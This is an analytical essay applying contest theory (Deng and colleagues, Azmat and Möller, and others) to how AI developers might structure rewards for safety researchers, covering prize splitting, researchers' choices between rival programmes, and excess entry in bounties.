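| Chance that a given rival is in the contest and ahead | One prize of $50,000 | Two prizes of $25,000 | One prize of $25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $50,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| 5% | $29,900 | $22,800 | $15,000 |
| 10% | $17,400 | $18,400 | $8,700 |
| 20% | $5,400 | $9,400 | $2,700 |
| 30% | $1,400 | $3,700 | $700 |

The two curves with a $50,000 budget cross at φ = 1/11, where the expected number of rivals ahead of an entrant is 10/11. A single prize is worth more than two prizes below that point and less above it.

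### Why the cost of effort does not affect the choice

The central result of Deng and colleagues (Theorem 1) is that people enter only a contest that offers someone of their skill the largest expected prize. This is surprising because a larger prize also provokes harder competition, so one might expect some people to settle for a smaller prize that takes much less work to win.

To see why they don't, let P_j(s) be the prize that somebody of skill s can expect in contest j. Within any one contest, effort rises with skill in equilibrium, so the rivals who finish ahead are the abler ones. The effort rule for a single contest still applies, and integrating it by parts gives an effort of β_j(s) = sP_j(s) − ∫₀ˢ P_j(t) dt. After paying for effort, the entrant therefore expects to gain

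P_j(s) − β_j(s)/s = (1/s) ∫₀ˢ P_j(t) dt.

If skill starts at zero, an entrant's gain is the average of the expected prizes at all lower skill levels. In the earlier three-person contest with one prize, for example, the gain of 0.083 at skill 0.5 is the average of the expected prize, t², over skill levels t from 0 to 0.5.

Suppose everyone enters a contest with the largest expected prize for their skill, and call that prize X(s). No contest offers more than X at any skill, so no contest can give a gain above the average of X over lower skills. The contest a person enters gives exactly that gain, because its expected prize equals X at every lower skill. Where less skilled people also enter it, this is true by assumption. Where they don't, its expected prize stays level as skill falls, because no more rivals get ahead. X never rises as skill falls, so the expected prize can't drop below X, and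 no contest offers more than X, so nobody can gain by switching contests.

The converse also holds. Suppose some people entered contest A although contest B offered them a larger expected prize. Between their skill level and that of the next less skilled person who enters B, B's expected prize stays the same as skill falls and A's cannot rise, so B offers more throughout. The person at the bottom of this range chose B, so they gain at least as much there as they would in A. B's larger expected prize over the range adds to the gain from entering B, so the people who entered A would have gained more in B, and this was not an equilibrium. If nobody less skilled enters B, then B offers more at every lower skill level and the same conclusion follows.

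Entrants' choice of contest depends only on how they rank by skill within the pool. If the most skilled researcher were twenty times as skilled as the median instead of twice, people would work different amounts but enter the same contests. *Competition among Parallel Contests* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) used an earlier model that left out effort and had organisers rank people directly by skill. Theorem 1 shows that entrants choose the same contests in both models.

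The argument also works when costs are not linear. If effort e costs c(e)/s, where c is any increasing function that starts at zero, the same proof holds with effort measured by c(e). The proof does require c to be the same for everyone. Someone with a full-time job and someone with two free months may have different c, even if they are equally skilled.

### A $50,000 prize and a $25,000 prize

Suppose 11 researchers can enter either of two winner-takes-all contests, one with a prize of $50,000 and the other with $25,000. The ablest possible researcher would win either, and so chooses the larger. Slightly less able people do the same until the expected prize there has fallen to $25,000. If q is the share of the pool that is abler than a given person, this happens when

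50,000 × (1 − q)^10 = 25,000,

or q = 6.7%. So the strongest 6.7% all choose the larger prize.

Everyone else has to divide between the contests in a way that keeps the two expected prizes equal. Let Φ₁ and Φ₂ be the shares of the pool that are abler than the person in question and enter the larger and smaller contests. Then 50,000(1 − Φ₁)^10 must equal 25,000(1 − Φ₂)^10. Taking tenth roots and using Φ₁ + Φ₂ = q gives

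Φ₁ = 1 − (2 − q)/2.072.

At q = 0.1 this is 0.083, so the larger prize attracts 83% of the top tenth. At q = 1 it is 0.52, so the larger prize attracts only 52% of all entrants. Each person outside the strongest 6.7% chooses the smaller prize with a probability of 52%.

With only two researchers, the exponent is 1 instead of 10. The top 50% then choose the larger prize, which attracts 67% of entrants in total. The next table adds a pool of 101 researchers.

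| Researchers in the pool | Strongest group, all of whom choose $50,000 | Share of all entrants who choose $50,000 | Chance that the ablest person present chooses $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 83% |
| 11 | 6.7% | 52% | 76% |
| 101 | 0.7% | 50.2% | 75% |

A larger prize has less effect on how many researchers enter a contest when the pool of researchers is larger, because small differences in crowding compound. Doubling a prize makes up for halving the chance of winning it. A researcher wins only if every rival is either weaker or in the other contest. If there is one rival, the chance of that must fall by half to halve the researcher's chance of winning, but if there are ten, a fall of about 7% for each is enough. A few extra entrants therefore cancel the attraction of the larger prize for ordinary researchers, but not for the very best, who expect to beat whoever enters.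 This strongest group is a much smaller share of a large pool, but it contains 0.7 people on average whether the pool has 11 members or 101.

Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic drew entrants from a shared pool of 11, and each paid its full biology reward ($50,000 and $35,000, respectively) to its best entrant. The strongest 3.5% would all choose OpenAI, which would attract 67% of the top tenth and 51% of everyone. Both companies actually use threshold awards, so these figures only show how little, in theory, the difference in rewards would affect the number of entrants each attracts.

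The best researchers' preference for the larger prize is also weaker than it looks. Suppose skill is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in the pool of 11. A researcher with the highest possible skill is sure to win either contest, but must do $43,200 worth of work to win the $50,000 prize and only $18,900 worth to win the $25,000 prize. The gains are about $6,800 and $6,100. They differ by only about $750, which a researcher might well give up to work with a more responsive developer.

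So far every researcher has had to enter one of the two contests. The same curves can also cover paid work elsewhere if we treat it as a contest that pays everyone the same regardless of performance. Suppose such work is worth $2,000 to each of the 11 researchers. When both prizes are $25,000, each contest attracts 2.5 people on average, and the weakest 55% of the pool take the paid work instead. If one organiser doubles its prize, its average rises to 3.0 while its rival's stays at 2.5. The rival's average doesn't fall because its weakest entrants are choosing between its contest and the $2,000, and neither has changed for them. But the rival loses its share of the strongest 6.7% of the pool, and weaker people take their place.

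This affects whether a larger reward increases the total amount of searching or only moves it between contests. In a closed pool, every entrant one organiser gains is lost to the other. If the pool is open, the extra entrants may all come from outside, in which case the other organiser gets weaker entrants but not fewer. The example is optimistic for the organisers, though, because the best researchers can presumably earn more than $2,000 elsewhere.

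### Announcing the number of entrants

An organiser can also decide whether to tell entrants, before they start work, how many rivals they have. Deng and colleagues find that telling them makes no difference, on average, to the prizes entrants expect, the effort they exert or the contests they choose.

Suppose the pool has two researchers, again with skill uniform between 0 and 1, and one of median skill has entered the $50,000 contest. The chance that the other researcher went elsewhere is one in three. If the organiser announces this, the median researcher does no work and collects $50,000. If the organiser instead announces a rival, the chance that the rival is more skilled is three in four, because the larger prize attracts everyone in the top half. The median researcher then expects to win $12,500 on average and does $6,250 worth of work. Averaged over both cases, the median researcher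 wins $25,000 and does about $4,200 worth of work, the same as if the organiser had announced nothing.

The general proof follows the same steps. Averaging the expected prize over every possible number of entrants gives the original expected-prize curve. Effort depends only on how the expected prize changes with skill, so average effort doesn't change either.

A developer may still care whether the amount of searching is steady or depends on how many people enter. If the organiser announces that there is only one entrant, that entrant won't search at all unless the contest also sets a minimum standard. If effort has convex costs, announcements also reduce average effort, because each extra unit of effort is more burdensome than the last. The result also requires people to choose a contest before they hear the number, so it doesn't cover a running count that newcomers can check while deciding.

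### Whether the best enter the richest contest

In Deng and colleagues' model, the ablest people always enter the contest with the largest first prize. Larger rewards also attract more entrants in an earlier model from DiPalantino and Vojnovic's *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions* (2009), where people choose among many all-pay contests on a website. However, participation rises only with the logarithm of the reward, whether the contests need similar skills or unrelated ones.

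When skills are similar, the logarithm follows from the expected-prize curve. With many contests and a large pool, the chance that nobody abler is in a given contest is about e^(−λ), where λ is the average number of abler people there. For the weakest entrants, λ is close to the average total number of entrants in the contest. They will spread out until the expected prize, V × e^(−λ), is the same in every contest, so λ equals the logarithm of V minus a constant. Doubling one prize then adds 0.69 entrants on average, whether the prize goes from $5,000 to $10,000 or from $50,000 to $100,000. Attracting more entrants by raising the prize therefore soon becomes very expensive.

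Azmat and Möller (2018), in *The Distribution of Talent Across Contests*, find that able people sometimes prefer a contest with smaller prizes. In their model, entrants are either able or less able, and they see who their rivals are before choosing how much effort to make. An able entrant expects to profit only if there are fewer able rivals than prizes. Otherwise, the able entrants compete until none of them expects to gain anything. Less able entrants expect to gain nothing in any contest, so they fill whatever places are left.

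Suppose two contests have 20 places each and the same budget. One offers a single prize and the other splits the budget into two equal prizes. If 3% of people are able and they divide evenly between the contests, an able entrant has a 56% chance of meeting no able rival and an 89% chance of meeting at most one. The single prize is then better, because 56% of the budget is more than 89% of half the budget. If 10% are able, the chances fall to 14% and 42%, and the two smaller prizes are better. The contests are equally attractive at 5%, or one able person per contest on average. Above that share, most able people choose the two-prize contest, which Azmat and Möller call reverse sorting. All of them choose the single prize only when fewer than about 1.8% of people are able.

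The two models are closer than they seem. If Deng and colleagues' model is given the same pair of prize structures, with 11 people choosing between two $50,000 contests, the strongest 6.7% all enter the contest with one prize. The top 18%, or about two people, split evenly, which again puts one in each contest. In any larger group, counting down from the top, more people enter the two-prize contest. So the answer depends on how many people count as "the best". The very best choose the large single prize, but most of a wider group of good researchers choose the contest with more prizes. Azmat and Möller's model can't separate the two groups because all its able entrants are identical, so the ablest person has no advantage over the second-ablest.

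For flaw-finding, a continuous range of skill seems more realistic than two kinds of people. But a developer may need the wider group if it wants many competent people to test a safeguard rather than one exceptional person. Reverse sorting also depends on the number of prizes. If two contests offer the same number, neither model gives able people a reason to prefer the one with smaller prizes.

Azmat and Möller tested their model on professional marathon runners, with results from 35 races between 1986 and 2009. They treated the five most famous races, which award more and steeper prizes, as the strong contests, and used Kenyan or Ethiopian origin as a measure of talent that doesn't depend on effort. As talented runners became more common, they became less likely to choose a famous race. One more East African opponent put off other top runners about as much as a $6,250 cut in the prize budget.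 Over the whole period, East Africans made up 18% of leading finishers in the famous races and 14% elsewhere. Talented runners therefore still favoured the richer races, but rather weakly, given that those races paid about eight times as much.

*The Ponds Dilemma* (Morgan, Sisak and Várdy, 2015) models a population so large that no single person affects the competition. Measured performance is skill plus luck, and everyone above a certain standard wins the same prize. People also have personal reasons to prefer one contest or the other. When one organiser raises its prizes, more people enter its contest and the standard for winning there rises. The strongest would probably meet either standard, so they choose the larger prize. The weakest would probably fail both, so they split evenly between the contests. The standard matters most to people in the middle, who tend to choose the contest with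 the smaller prize.

A contest with a larger prize can therefore end up with a less able field. In one of Morgan and colleagues' examples, a prize about 10% larger attracts entrants of lower average ability than its rival, even though the very best prefer it. The larger prize deters so many entrants of middling ability that weak ones are over-represented. This is consistent with Deng and colleagues' claim about the ablest entrants, but it gives developers a good reason not to judge a reward by the average quality of the reports it brings in.

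In the same model, terms other than prize size also affect entry. A stipend for taking part attracts the most and least able people but deters those of middling ability, and can even reduce the number of entrants. Extra prizes of the same size attract everybody, especially people of middling ability. More accurate judging attracts able people and deters weaker ones, though it makes little difference to those who are almost certain to win or lose. A developer that already has the money and wants to attract people of middling ability should therefore add prizes before stipends.

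Morgan and colleagues also explain why people so often assume that larger prizes attract better entrants. When the alternative is a fixed payment elsewhere, the chance of entering does rise steadily with ability, because ability raises the value of the contest but not of the alternative. The assumption fails when the alternative is another contest, where ability is also valuable. A developer offering the only safety bounty could therefore rely on it, but one with several competitors could not.

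They differ most from Deng and colleagues on how people of similar skill choose. In a very large population where money is nearly all that matters, such people tend to make the same choice, either entering the contest with the larger prize or avoiding it, because no single entrant makes the competition noticeably harder for the others. In a small pool, they spread out across contests because each entrant does make it noticeably harder. Specialised safety programmes, which select experienced applicants, seem closer to the small pool.

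### Five premises

Theorem 1 and the figures for the two-prize example depend on the following premises.

- Each person enters one contest. Many organisers insist on this, and most of the literature assumes it. Deng and colleagues leave entry into several contests at once for future research. Without a rule, the premise could still hold for lack of time, since a month spent on one model's safeguards is a month not spent on another's.
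- One skill counts equally everywhere. Somebody who would beat a rival in one contest would also beat that rival in the other. If a researcher knows one developer's models unusually well, the size of the prize may matter less than the fit.
- People's skills are independent. Knowing that one entrant is strong says nothing about the others. The binomial formula needs this, and it would give the wrong chances of winning if a new technique made many researchers strong at once.
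- Everyone knows the rules. Before choosing, people see every prize, know how many others are in the pool and how skill varies, and trust each organiser to rank entrants correctly. Awards at a developer's discretion break this premise.
- Money is the only goal. People maximise their expected prize minus the cost of their effort, with no aversion to risk and no preference between organisers. The figures for the ablest researcher suggest that this premise is fragile, since a preference worth more than $750 would be enough to change the choice.

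## How rival organisers set their prizes

So far only the entrants have made choices, but organisers can also respond to each other. If OpenAI split its biology reward into several smaller ones, Anthropic would have to decide whether to follow. Deng and colleagues treat this as a two-stage game in which all the organisers first announce how they will divide their budgets, and the entrants then respond as described above. The organisers do not choose the size of their budgets in this game.

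An organiser with an *effort aim* wants to get the most work out of its entrants. One with a *participation aim* wants to attract as many entrants as possible above some level of skill. The two aims lead to opposite advice.

### One prize, whatever the rivals do

Deng and colleagues prove that winner-takes-all is a *dominant strategy* for an organiser that aims to elicit effort. This means that it does at least as well as any other prize structure, whatever rival organisers do. The result holds even though most entrants can expect little from a single prize and may prefer a rival that offers several.

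This example uses the earlier pool of three entrants, with skill uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and two organisers who each have a budget of 1.

| Own prizes | Rival's prizes | Average number of entrants | Total effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | One | 1.50 | 0.188 |
| Two equal | One | 1.73 | 0.038 |
| One | Two equal | 1.27 | 0.211 |
| Two equal | Two equal | 1.50 | 0.031 |

If an organiser switches from one prize to two equal prizes while its rival keeps a single prize, it attracts 15% more entrants but loses four-fifths of the effort. The strongest 29% of the pool all enter the rival's contest. The example exaggerates the loss because the pool is so small that an entrant rarely faces more than one opponent, and two entrants with two equal prizes each win one regardless of effort. In a pool of 11, the same switch attracts 9% more entrants and reduces effort by 17%.

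The proof is easiest to follow by asking what each dollar of the budget buys. In equilibrium, effort rises with skill at the rate β′(s) = sP′(s), so at skill s each extra dollar of expected prize takes s units of effort. Everybody abler than s has climbed the same step. The organiser's spending on this step is the height of the step times the number of people who climb it, and each dollar of that spending buys s units of effort. Total effort therefore equals the budget times the average skill at which the organiser spends it. (Any money that goes to last place in a full field buys nothing, because people receive it however little they do.)

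Winner-takes-all can be compared with another division of the same budget by counting off the money dollar by dollar from the top of each expected-prize curve. The winner-takes-all curve starts higher and crosses the other curve only once. Deng and colleagues show this by dividing the other curve by the winner-takes-all curve. The ratio is a sum of powers of φ/(1 − φ) with no negative terms, so it never falls as φ rises and can pass 1 only once. The same reasoning shows that the winner-takes-all curve is steeper at first and flatter later.

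These two *single-crossing* properties are enough to compare the contests. Once the organiser has spent a given amount, the person at the margin of the winner-takes-all contest has fewer people ahead inside the contest and expects a larger prize. People in other contests are ahead of this person only if they can expect at least as much there, so the larger expected prize means fewer people are ahead in those contests too. With fewer people ahead in the whole pool, the person at the margin is more skilled and the dollar buys more effort. Rival organisers' prizes affect how many people are ahead elsewhere but can't reverse the comparison, so the organiser needs no information about its rivals.

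The theorem covers any organiser that wants to maximise a weighted sum of entrants' efforts, with at least as much weight on higher ranks as on lower ones. That sum could include everyone's effort, only the highest effort or only the top five. The theorem does not cover a developer that cares mainly about the second-highest effort, perhaps because it wants a second team to search thoroughly enough to check the first. It also assumes that costs are linear. When costs are convex enough, a lone organiser can gain slightly from offering a second prize, and a rival with a tiny budget would hardly change that.

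### Equal prizes for a participation aim

Suppose instead that a developer wants as many qualified people as possible to look at its model. The number who enter then depends on the prize that someone who only just qualifies can expect. Raising that expected prize attracts more qualified people, regardless of how much of the budget goes to abler entrants.

An equal-prize contest is best for this aim. Deng and colleagues' proof (Theorem 4) uses the fact that every prize structure is a mixture of equal-prize contests. Prizes of $30,000 and $20,000, for example, amount to a single prize of $10,000 plus two equal prizes of $20,000. A mixture can't offer the marginal person more per dollar than the best contest in it does, so the organiser should put the whole budget into that contest.

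To find it, divide a budget of 1 into k equal prizes in the general formula for the expected-prize curve. For a pool of n people, the result is

ξ_k(φ) = (1/k) × Σ C(n − 1, l − 1) × φ^(l−1) × (1 − φ)^(n−l),

where l runs from 1 to k. This is the chance that fewer than k rivals are in the contest and ahead, divided by k. (The paper prints the exponent of φ as l in its special formula for equal prizes, but its general formula gives l − 1.)

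Suppose there are 11 researchers, and each rival has a 0.2 chance of being in the contest and ahead of the marginal qualified researcher. The chances that exactly 0, 1, 2 and 3 rivals are ahead are then 0.107, 0.268, 0.302 and 0.201.

| Number of equal prizes | Chance of winning one | Expected prize per unit of budget | Expected prize from $50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.107 | 0.107 | $5,400 |
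| 2 | 0.376 | 0.188 | $9,400 |
| 3 | 0.678 | 0.226 | $11,300 |
| 4 | 0.879 | 0.220 | $11,000 |
| 5 | 0.967 | 0.193 | $9,700 |

Three prizes are best, and they offer the marginal researcher more than twice as much as a single prize. A fourth prize would not help, because the chance of finishing fourth (0.201) is lower than the average chance of finishing in each of the first three places (0.226).

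An organiser can't look up the figure of 0.2, because it depends on who enters, which depends on every organiser's prizes. Two organisers with equal budgets would each face this figure if both wanted people from the top 40% of the pool and each attracted half of them. Deng and colleagues show that when all organisers set the same skill threshold, an equilibrium exists and a computer can find it quickly. For two equal budgets and a pool of 11 people, their method gives the following.

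| Group that both organisers want | Share of the pool that each attracts from it | Best number of equal prizes |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 5% | 1 |
| Top 20% | 10% | 2 |
| Top 40% | 20% | 3 |
| Everybody | 50% | 7 |

The case for splitting the budget to attract participants depends on which participants the organiser wants. An organiser that wants only the very best should still offer one prize. One that wants everybody should offer seven prizes, even though it can expect only five or six entrants, so nearly everyone who enters gets paid.

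Competition for entrants can also be wasteful. Suppose both organisers want entrants from the top 40% by skill. If each offers one prize, each attracts an average of 2.2 such people. If one switches to three prizes, it attracts 2.7 and its rival 1.7. The rival then has reason to switch too, which returns both to 2.2. But if skill is uniform between 0 and 1, total effort in each contest is now 48% lower than it was with one prize. Two developers competing to show how many experts had examined their models could therefore end up with about half as much examination from the same number of experts.

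Organisers can also influence who takes part by vetting applicants. OpenAI and Anthropic both do this for their biology programmes, so they don't need to design prizes that keep unqualified people out. They might still offer several prizes to attract more of the qualified people, though probably fewer than they would need to attract everybody.

### Luck weakens the case for several prizes

In Deng and colleagues' model, the entrant who works harder always finishes ahead. *Competition among contests* (Azmat and Möller, 2009) includes luck. Two organisers with equal budgets run identical Tullock contests, and equally able entrants choose between them. Organisers who aim to attract entrants offer several prizes only if results are sensitive enough to effort, and the winner's share falls as that sensitivity rises.

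Suppose there are three entrants, and each of your two rivals is equally likely to choose either contest. At the extreme where results are pure luck, nobody works, and everyone in a contest has an equal chance at each prize. With a single prize of 1, you collect all of it if you are alone, half on average if one rival joins you and a third if both do, which gives an overall average of 0.58. With two prizes of one half, a lone entrant collects only 0.5, because the organiser keeps the second prize. This lowers the overall average to 0.46, so a single prize is more attractive when results are pure luck.

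If effort alone decides the result, equally able entrants gain something only when there are at least as many prizes as entrants. The same is true of the able entrants in Azmat and Möller's 2018 model. If an entrant has a one-in-four chance of facing no rivals and a three-in-four chance of facing at most one, a single prize of 1 is worth 0.25 to that entrant. Splitting it into two equal prizes raises the value to about 0.38 (half of 0.75), so two prizes attract more people.

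*Competition amongst Contests*, an earlier draft by Azmat and Möller, proves the pure-luck result for any number of entrants. The result depends on entrants being indifferent to risk. The paper also finds that winner-takes-all is the equilibrium when organisers aim for effort. An organiser that adds prizes attracts more people but loses more from the weaker incentive than it gains from the larger field.

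In the draft, Azmat and Möller test the participation result on professional road races, where organisers plausibly want to attract runners. Luck appears to matter more over longer distances, since past performance correctly predicted the winner of 43% of 5-kilometre races but only 20% of marathons. As the model predicts, the first prize was larger relative to the second in longer races, but the ratio rose by only four percentage points between 5 and 42 kilometres, a small change given the large difference in predictability. Marathons and short races also differ in many other ways. Azmat and Möller control for several of them, but I would not put much weight on the result for safety testing, which is so unlike running.

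If finding a flaw depends heavily on luck, a single large reward may attract at least as many testers as several small ones, provided the testers don't mind the risk. A developer that wants more testers to take part should therefore split its reward less than the table for 11 researchers suggests.

### Why competition does not soften the contest

An organiser can make a contest easier by changing its prize structure or by judging entries less strictly, so that luck counts for more and people have less reason to exert themselves. *From Monopoly to Competition* (Deng, Gafni and colleagues, 2021) allows organisers almost any rule for turning effort into prizes. It finds that the contest a monopolist would choose, the one that gets the most effort from any given number of entrants, remains an equilibrium choice when organisers compete. Choosing it is a dominant strategy if entrants find every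 available contest less attractive as more people join it.

In their argument, entrants are equally able and have linear costs, so the prize money either pays for effort or stays with the entrants as gain. If anybody enters, an organiser gets effort worth the whole prize minus what the entrants keep. Suppose it makes its contest less competitive so that entrants keep more. More people enter, which leaves the rival contests less crowded, so the people still there keep more too. Entrants move until every contest is equally attractive, so the gain per entrant rises everywhere, including in the less competitive contest. That contest now has more entrants who each keep more, so together they keep a larger share of its prize.

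The organiser's only gain from attracting another entrant is a lower risk that nobody enters. The extra entrant makes that difference only when no one else has entered, and then they collect the whole prize without doing any work. The organiser's gain is therefore never greater than what the entrant keeps.

Suppose two researchers choose between two contests, each with a prize of 1. In the simplest Tullock contest, where the chance of winning is proportional to effort, they do work worth 0.5 in total if they enter the same contest and none if they don't. Each researcher enters either contest with probability one half, so each organiser gets work worth 0.125 on average. If one organiser judges a little more accurately, so that the chance of winning is proportional to effort raised to the power 1.2, the researchers do work worth 0.6 in total when they meet there. Each now enters that contest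 with probability 15/31, and its organiser gets 0.140 on average. More accurate judging therefore gets the organiser 12% more effort on average, even though the contest attracts 3% fewer entrants.

In the journal version, *From monopoly to competition*, Deng, Gafni and colleagues (2025) list the assumptions behind this result. Entrants are equally able and choose between contests in the same way, costs are linear, everyone knows all the relevant facts, and the organiser always pays out a fixed prize in full. The last assumption fits threshold awards poorly. In the model, a lone entrant wins without any effort, whereas the only participant in a universal-jailbreak programme must still find a universal jailbreak to win. A developer that gets useful work from a lone entrant therefore gains more from ensuring that someone enters than an organiser in the model does.

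The result also depends on assuming that all researchers choose between contests in the same way. If three equally able researchers choose at random between two contests in which the harder worker always wins, each organiser gets an average total effort of 0.5. Suppose one organiser softens its contest by making each entrant's chance of winning proportional to effort raised to the power 1.5, and two of the researchers settle there while the third stays with the rival. No researcher gains by moving, and the organiser of the softer contest gets 0.75. With a small group of testers who know each other's habits, a softer contest may therefore benefit its organiser by securing regular participants. OpenAI's loyalty bonuses for security researchers may have a similar purpose.

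The accounting argument also fails when entrants have private differences in skill, because what the organiser and the entrants receive no longer adds up to a constant. Theorem 3 of the prize-design paper proves that case separately. It's reassuring that two such different arguments favour winner-takes-all, but both concern effort. Deng, Gafni and colleagues also describe a contrary result by Stouras and colleagues (2020) for organisers who want the highest-quality submission. Those organisers do better to attract entrants with several prizes when quality is sensitive to effort, and to offer one prize when it isn't. A developer looking for a single severe flaw therefore can't assume that the result for total effort applies.

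The equilibrium also leaves entrants with the smallest total gain of any combination of contests the organisers could choose. This does no harm in the model, because the number of entrants is fixed. But real testers can stop testing, so leaving them with so little may shrink the pool that every developer relies on.

### Organisers who value skill itself

A third aim is to attract the most valuable group of people, regardless of how hard they work. A developer might have this aim if it believed that a few hours of an expert's time were worth more than a month of a novice's. Deng and colleagues studied this aim in their 2022 model, which has no costly effort. Each organiser assigns a value to every level of skill and wants to maximise the total value of the people it attracts.

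Even with a single rival whose prizes are known, finding the best response is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can solve every case quickly as the problem grows. The problem resembles packing a bag of limited size with items of different weights and values. A rival may offer roughly the same expected prize to everyone in a wide band of skill. The organiser then has to decide in which bands to outbid the rival, and the band with the best value per dollar may not fit within the budget alongside the others. The difficulty matters less in practice, because Deng and colleagues also give a reasonably fast method that comes as close to the best response as the organiser likes, and a developer with a dozen candidates and three or four prizes could compare many of the options directly.

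Under this aim, the order of announcement also matters. Deng and colleagues let organisers choose any expected-prize curve that never rises as φ increases, which real prizes can approximate closely in a large pool. An organiser that has seen its rivals' prizes can then secure at least its budget's share of the pool's total value. With $35,000 against $50,000, that is 41%. An organiser that announces first can't be sure of more than this share, because a rival can copy its offer, scaled to the rival's own budget. The best guarantee that Deng and colleagues construct for it is one-sixteenth of the share, or under 3%. These worst cases assume a rival that tries to do as much damage as possible, so they probably exaggerate the danger for safety programmes. Under an effort aim, the order doesn't matter because winner-takes-all is dominant.

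The 2022 model also answers a practical question. Could a developer attract better people by dividing its budget among several contests of its own? Deng and colleagues show how to merge contests. For each level of expected prize, add up the shares of the pool that the separate contests would attract. The result is the curve of a single combined contest, and the same people enter it as entered the separate ones. Anything an organiser could achieve with several contests it could therefore achieve with one, so dividing the budget gains nothing. (For the same reason, an organiser can treat all its rivals as one large rival.)

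If the aim is to maximise total effort, splitting the budget between contests is worse than running one. In the pool of three, one contest with a prize of 2 produces total effort of 1.0, while two contests with prizes of 1 produce 0.375 between them, because people often have no opponent. In a pool of 11 the loss is smaller, with total effort falling from 1.67 to 1.33. But these models assume that each person has a single skill that counts equally in every contest, so the argument for merging doesn't apply to a developer that runs separate contests for biology and cyberattacks to reach different specialists.

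### Entering several contests at once

All the models above allow each person to enter only one contest, but a safety researcher with enough time might prefer to enter two. Deng, Gafni and colleagues describe a model that allows this, from *Parallel Innovation Contests* by Körpeoğlu, Korpeoglu and Hafalır (2022). Each organiser offers a single prize and chooses its size, aiming to get the best possible submission for the least money. The quality of a submission is partly random. In several cases, the organisers are better off when entrants enter more than one contest.

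An example with invented numbers illustrates when this might be true of flaw-finding. Suppose that ten researchers each have a 10% chance of finding a severe flaw if they spend all their time on one model. If five work on each of two models, each developer has a 41% chance of hearing about at least one flaw. If all ten split their time equally between the models, and their chance per model falls to 5%, each developer's chance is almost the same, at 40%, but the developers have more reports to read. If what a researcher learns on one model is just as useful on the other, however, the chance per model stays at 10% and each developer's chance of hearing about a flaw rises to 65%.

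Whether developers should welcome shared entrants therefore depends on how much of the work carries over from one developer to another. A rule that ties researchers to one developer wastes their knowledge if most of the work carries over, but loses almost nothing if little does. Sharing also means that every entrant faces nine rivals for each prize instead of four and may decide to work less, a drawback not included in the numbers.

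### What each aim predicts

These results differ mostly because they assume different aims for the organiser, so a developer should settle its aim before it considers what its rivals offer. For a programme that already vets its applicants, aiming for effort seems more natural, and the case for a single prize is then strong. The case is weaker for a new programme that few qualified people have heard of. The table assumes that entrants care only about expected money and, except in the last row, that budgets are fixed.

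| Aim | Main assumptions | Predicted prizes | Advice to an AI developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most total effort, or most from the top few | Private skill, linear costs, one contest each (Deng and colleagues, 2025) | One prize, whatever rivals do | Put the whole budget on first place and don't copy a rival that splits its own. |
| Most effort, with a free choice of rules | Equally able entrants, prize always paid (Deng, Gafni and colleagues) | One prize, judged as accurately as possible | Don't relax the judging to attract entrants, unless a few regulars make up the field. |
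| Most entrants above a skill level | Private skill, harder worker always ahead (Deng and colleagues, 2025) | Equal prizes, more of them when the required skill is lower | Estimate how many qualified people will come. Offer one prize if you want only the very best, and several if you want a wider group. |
| Most entrants of any kind | Equally able entrants, identical Tullock contests (Azmat and Möller, 2009) | One prize if luck dominates, several if effort does | Split the reward less when finding a flaw is largely a matter of luck. |
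| Best single submission | Quality sensitive to effort (Stouras and colleagues) | Several prizes | Consider a second prize if too few people enter. |
| Most valuable group of entrants | Effort ignored, rivals' prizes known (Deng and colleagues, 2022) | No general rule | Compare options by computer, keep the budget in one contest, and announce after rivals if possible. |
| Best submission for the least money | Entry into several contests, partly random quality (Körpeoğlu and colleagues) | One prize, assumed and not derived | Let researchers work for rivals too if their methods carry over between models. |

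## Whether a bounty for the first finder is a contest

In most of the models above, an organiser sets aside a fixed sum, ranks the entrants and pays out all the money, even if the winner did almost nothing. With a bounty, people also do the work whether or not they are paid, but the developer pays only for findings that meet a standard, and usually pays only the first person to report each one. It may pay dozens of people for different flaws, or nobody, so it can't know in advance what it will spend.

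### Five researchers and one flaw

Suppose a model has one flaw and five researchers look for it, each with an independent 0.2 chance of finding it. The developer pays $50,000 to one finder, chosen at random if several succeed. The random choice represents who reports first, because equally able researchers are equally likely to do so.

All five fail with probability 0.8^5, or 0.328, so somebody finds the flaw with probability 0.672. The developer pays $33,616 on average, and each researcher can expect a fifth of this, or $6,723, before costs. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of researchers. Its last column assumes that finding the flaw is worth $50,000 to the developer.

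| Researchers | Chance that somebody finds the flaw | Expected reward for each | Value added by the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.200 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| 3 | 0.488 | $8,133 | $6,400 |
| 5 | 0.672 | $6,723 | $4,096 |
| 6 | 0.738 | $6,149 | $3,277 |
| 11 | 0.914 | $4,155 | $1,074 |
| 12 | 0.931 | $3,880 | $859 |

Unlike a rank-order contest without a minimum standard, a bounty can be useful with only one researcher, because the first researcher to join the search adds the most value.

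The standard also undermines Deng and colleagues' result that the ablest people enter the contest with the largest first prize. The difficulty of the task matters with a bounty, but not in their model, where somebody always wins. Even an excellent researcher with no rivals might have a 10% chance of earning $50,000 from one developer and a 30% chance of earning $25,000 from another. The smaller reward would then be more attractive, because its expected value is $7,500, compared with $5,000 for the larger one.

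### Too many researchers, or too few

The sixth researcher expects a reward of $6,149 but adds only $3,277 of value. The other $2,872 comes from the first five, who each lose $574 in expected reward. The result is excess entry: a sixth researcher whose search would cost between $3,277 and $6,149 gains by joining, although the search costs more than it adds.

If a search costs $4,000, eleven researchers join, because a twelfth would expect to win only $3,880. Five would be better, because their chance of finding the flaw is worth $33,616 and their work costs $20,000, for a net gain of $13,616. With eleven, the net gain is only $1,705.

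Patent races have the same problem. *Distributional Competition* (2026) explains that each firm wants to win the whole patent, but society gains only from getting the invention sooner than the other firms would have produced it.

Excess entry here depends on people searching at the same time. A sixth researcher who started only after the other five had failed would never take a reward from them, and so would expect to earn $3,277, exactly the value added by the extra search. A developer could therefore avoid the waste by inviting people one at a time, but it would find some flaws later, and an attacker might find them first.

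When the reward is far below the flaw's value, the problem reverses and too few researchers join. If finding the flaw is worth $1 million, the sixth researcher adds $65,536 of value but still expects only $6,149. If each search costs $4,000, eleven researchers still join, but eighteen would now be best. The sixth researcher's expected reward equals the value they add when the flaw is worth about $94,000, nearly twice the reward.

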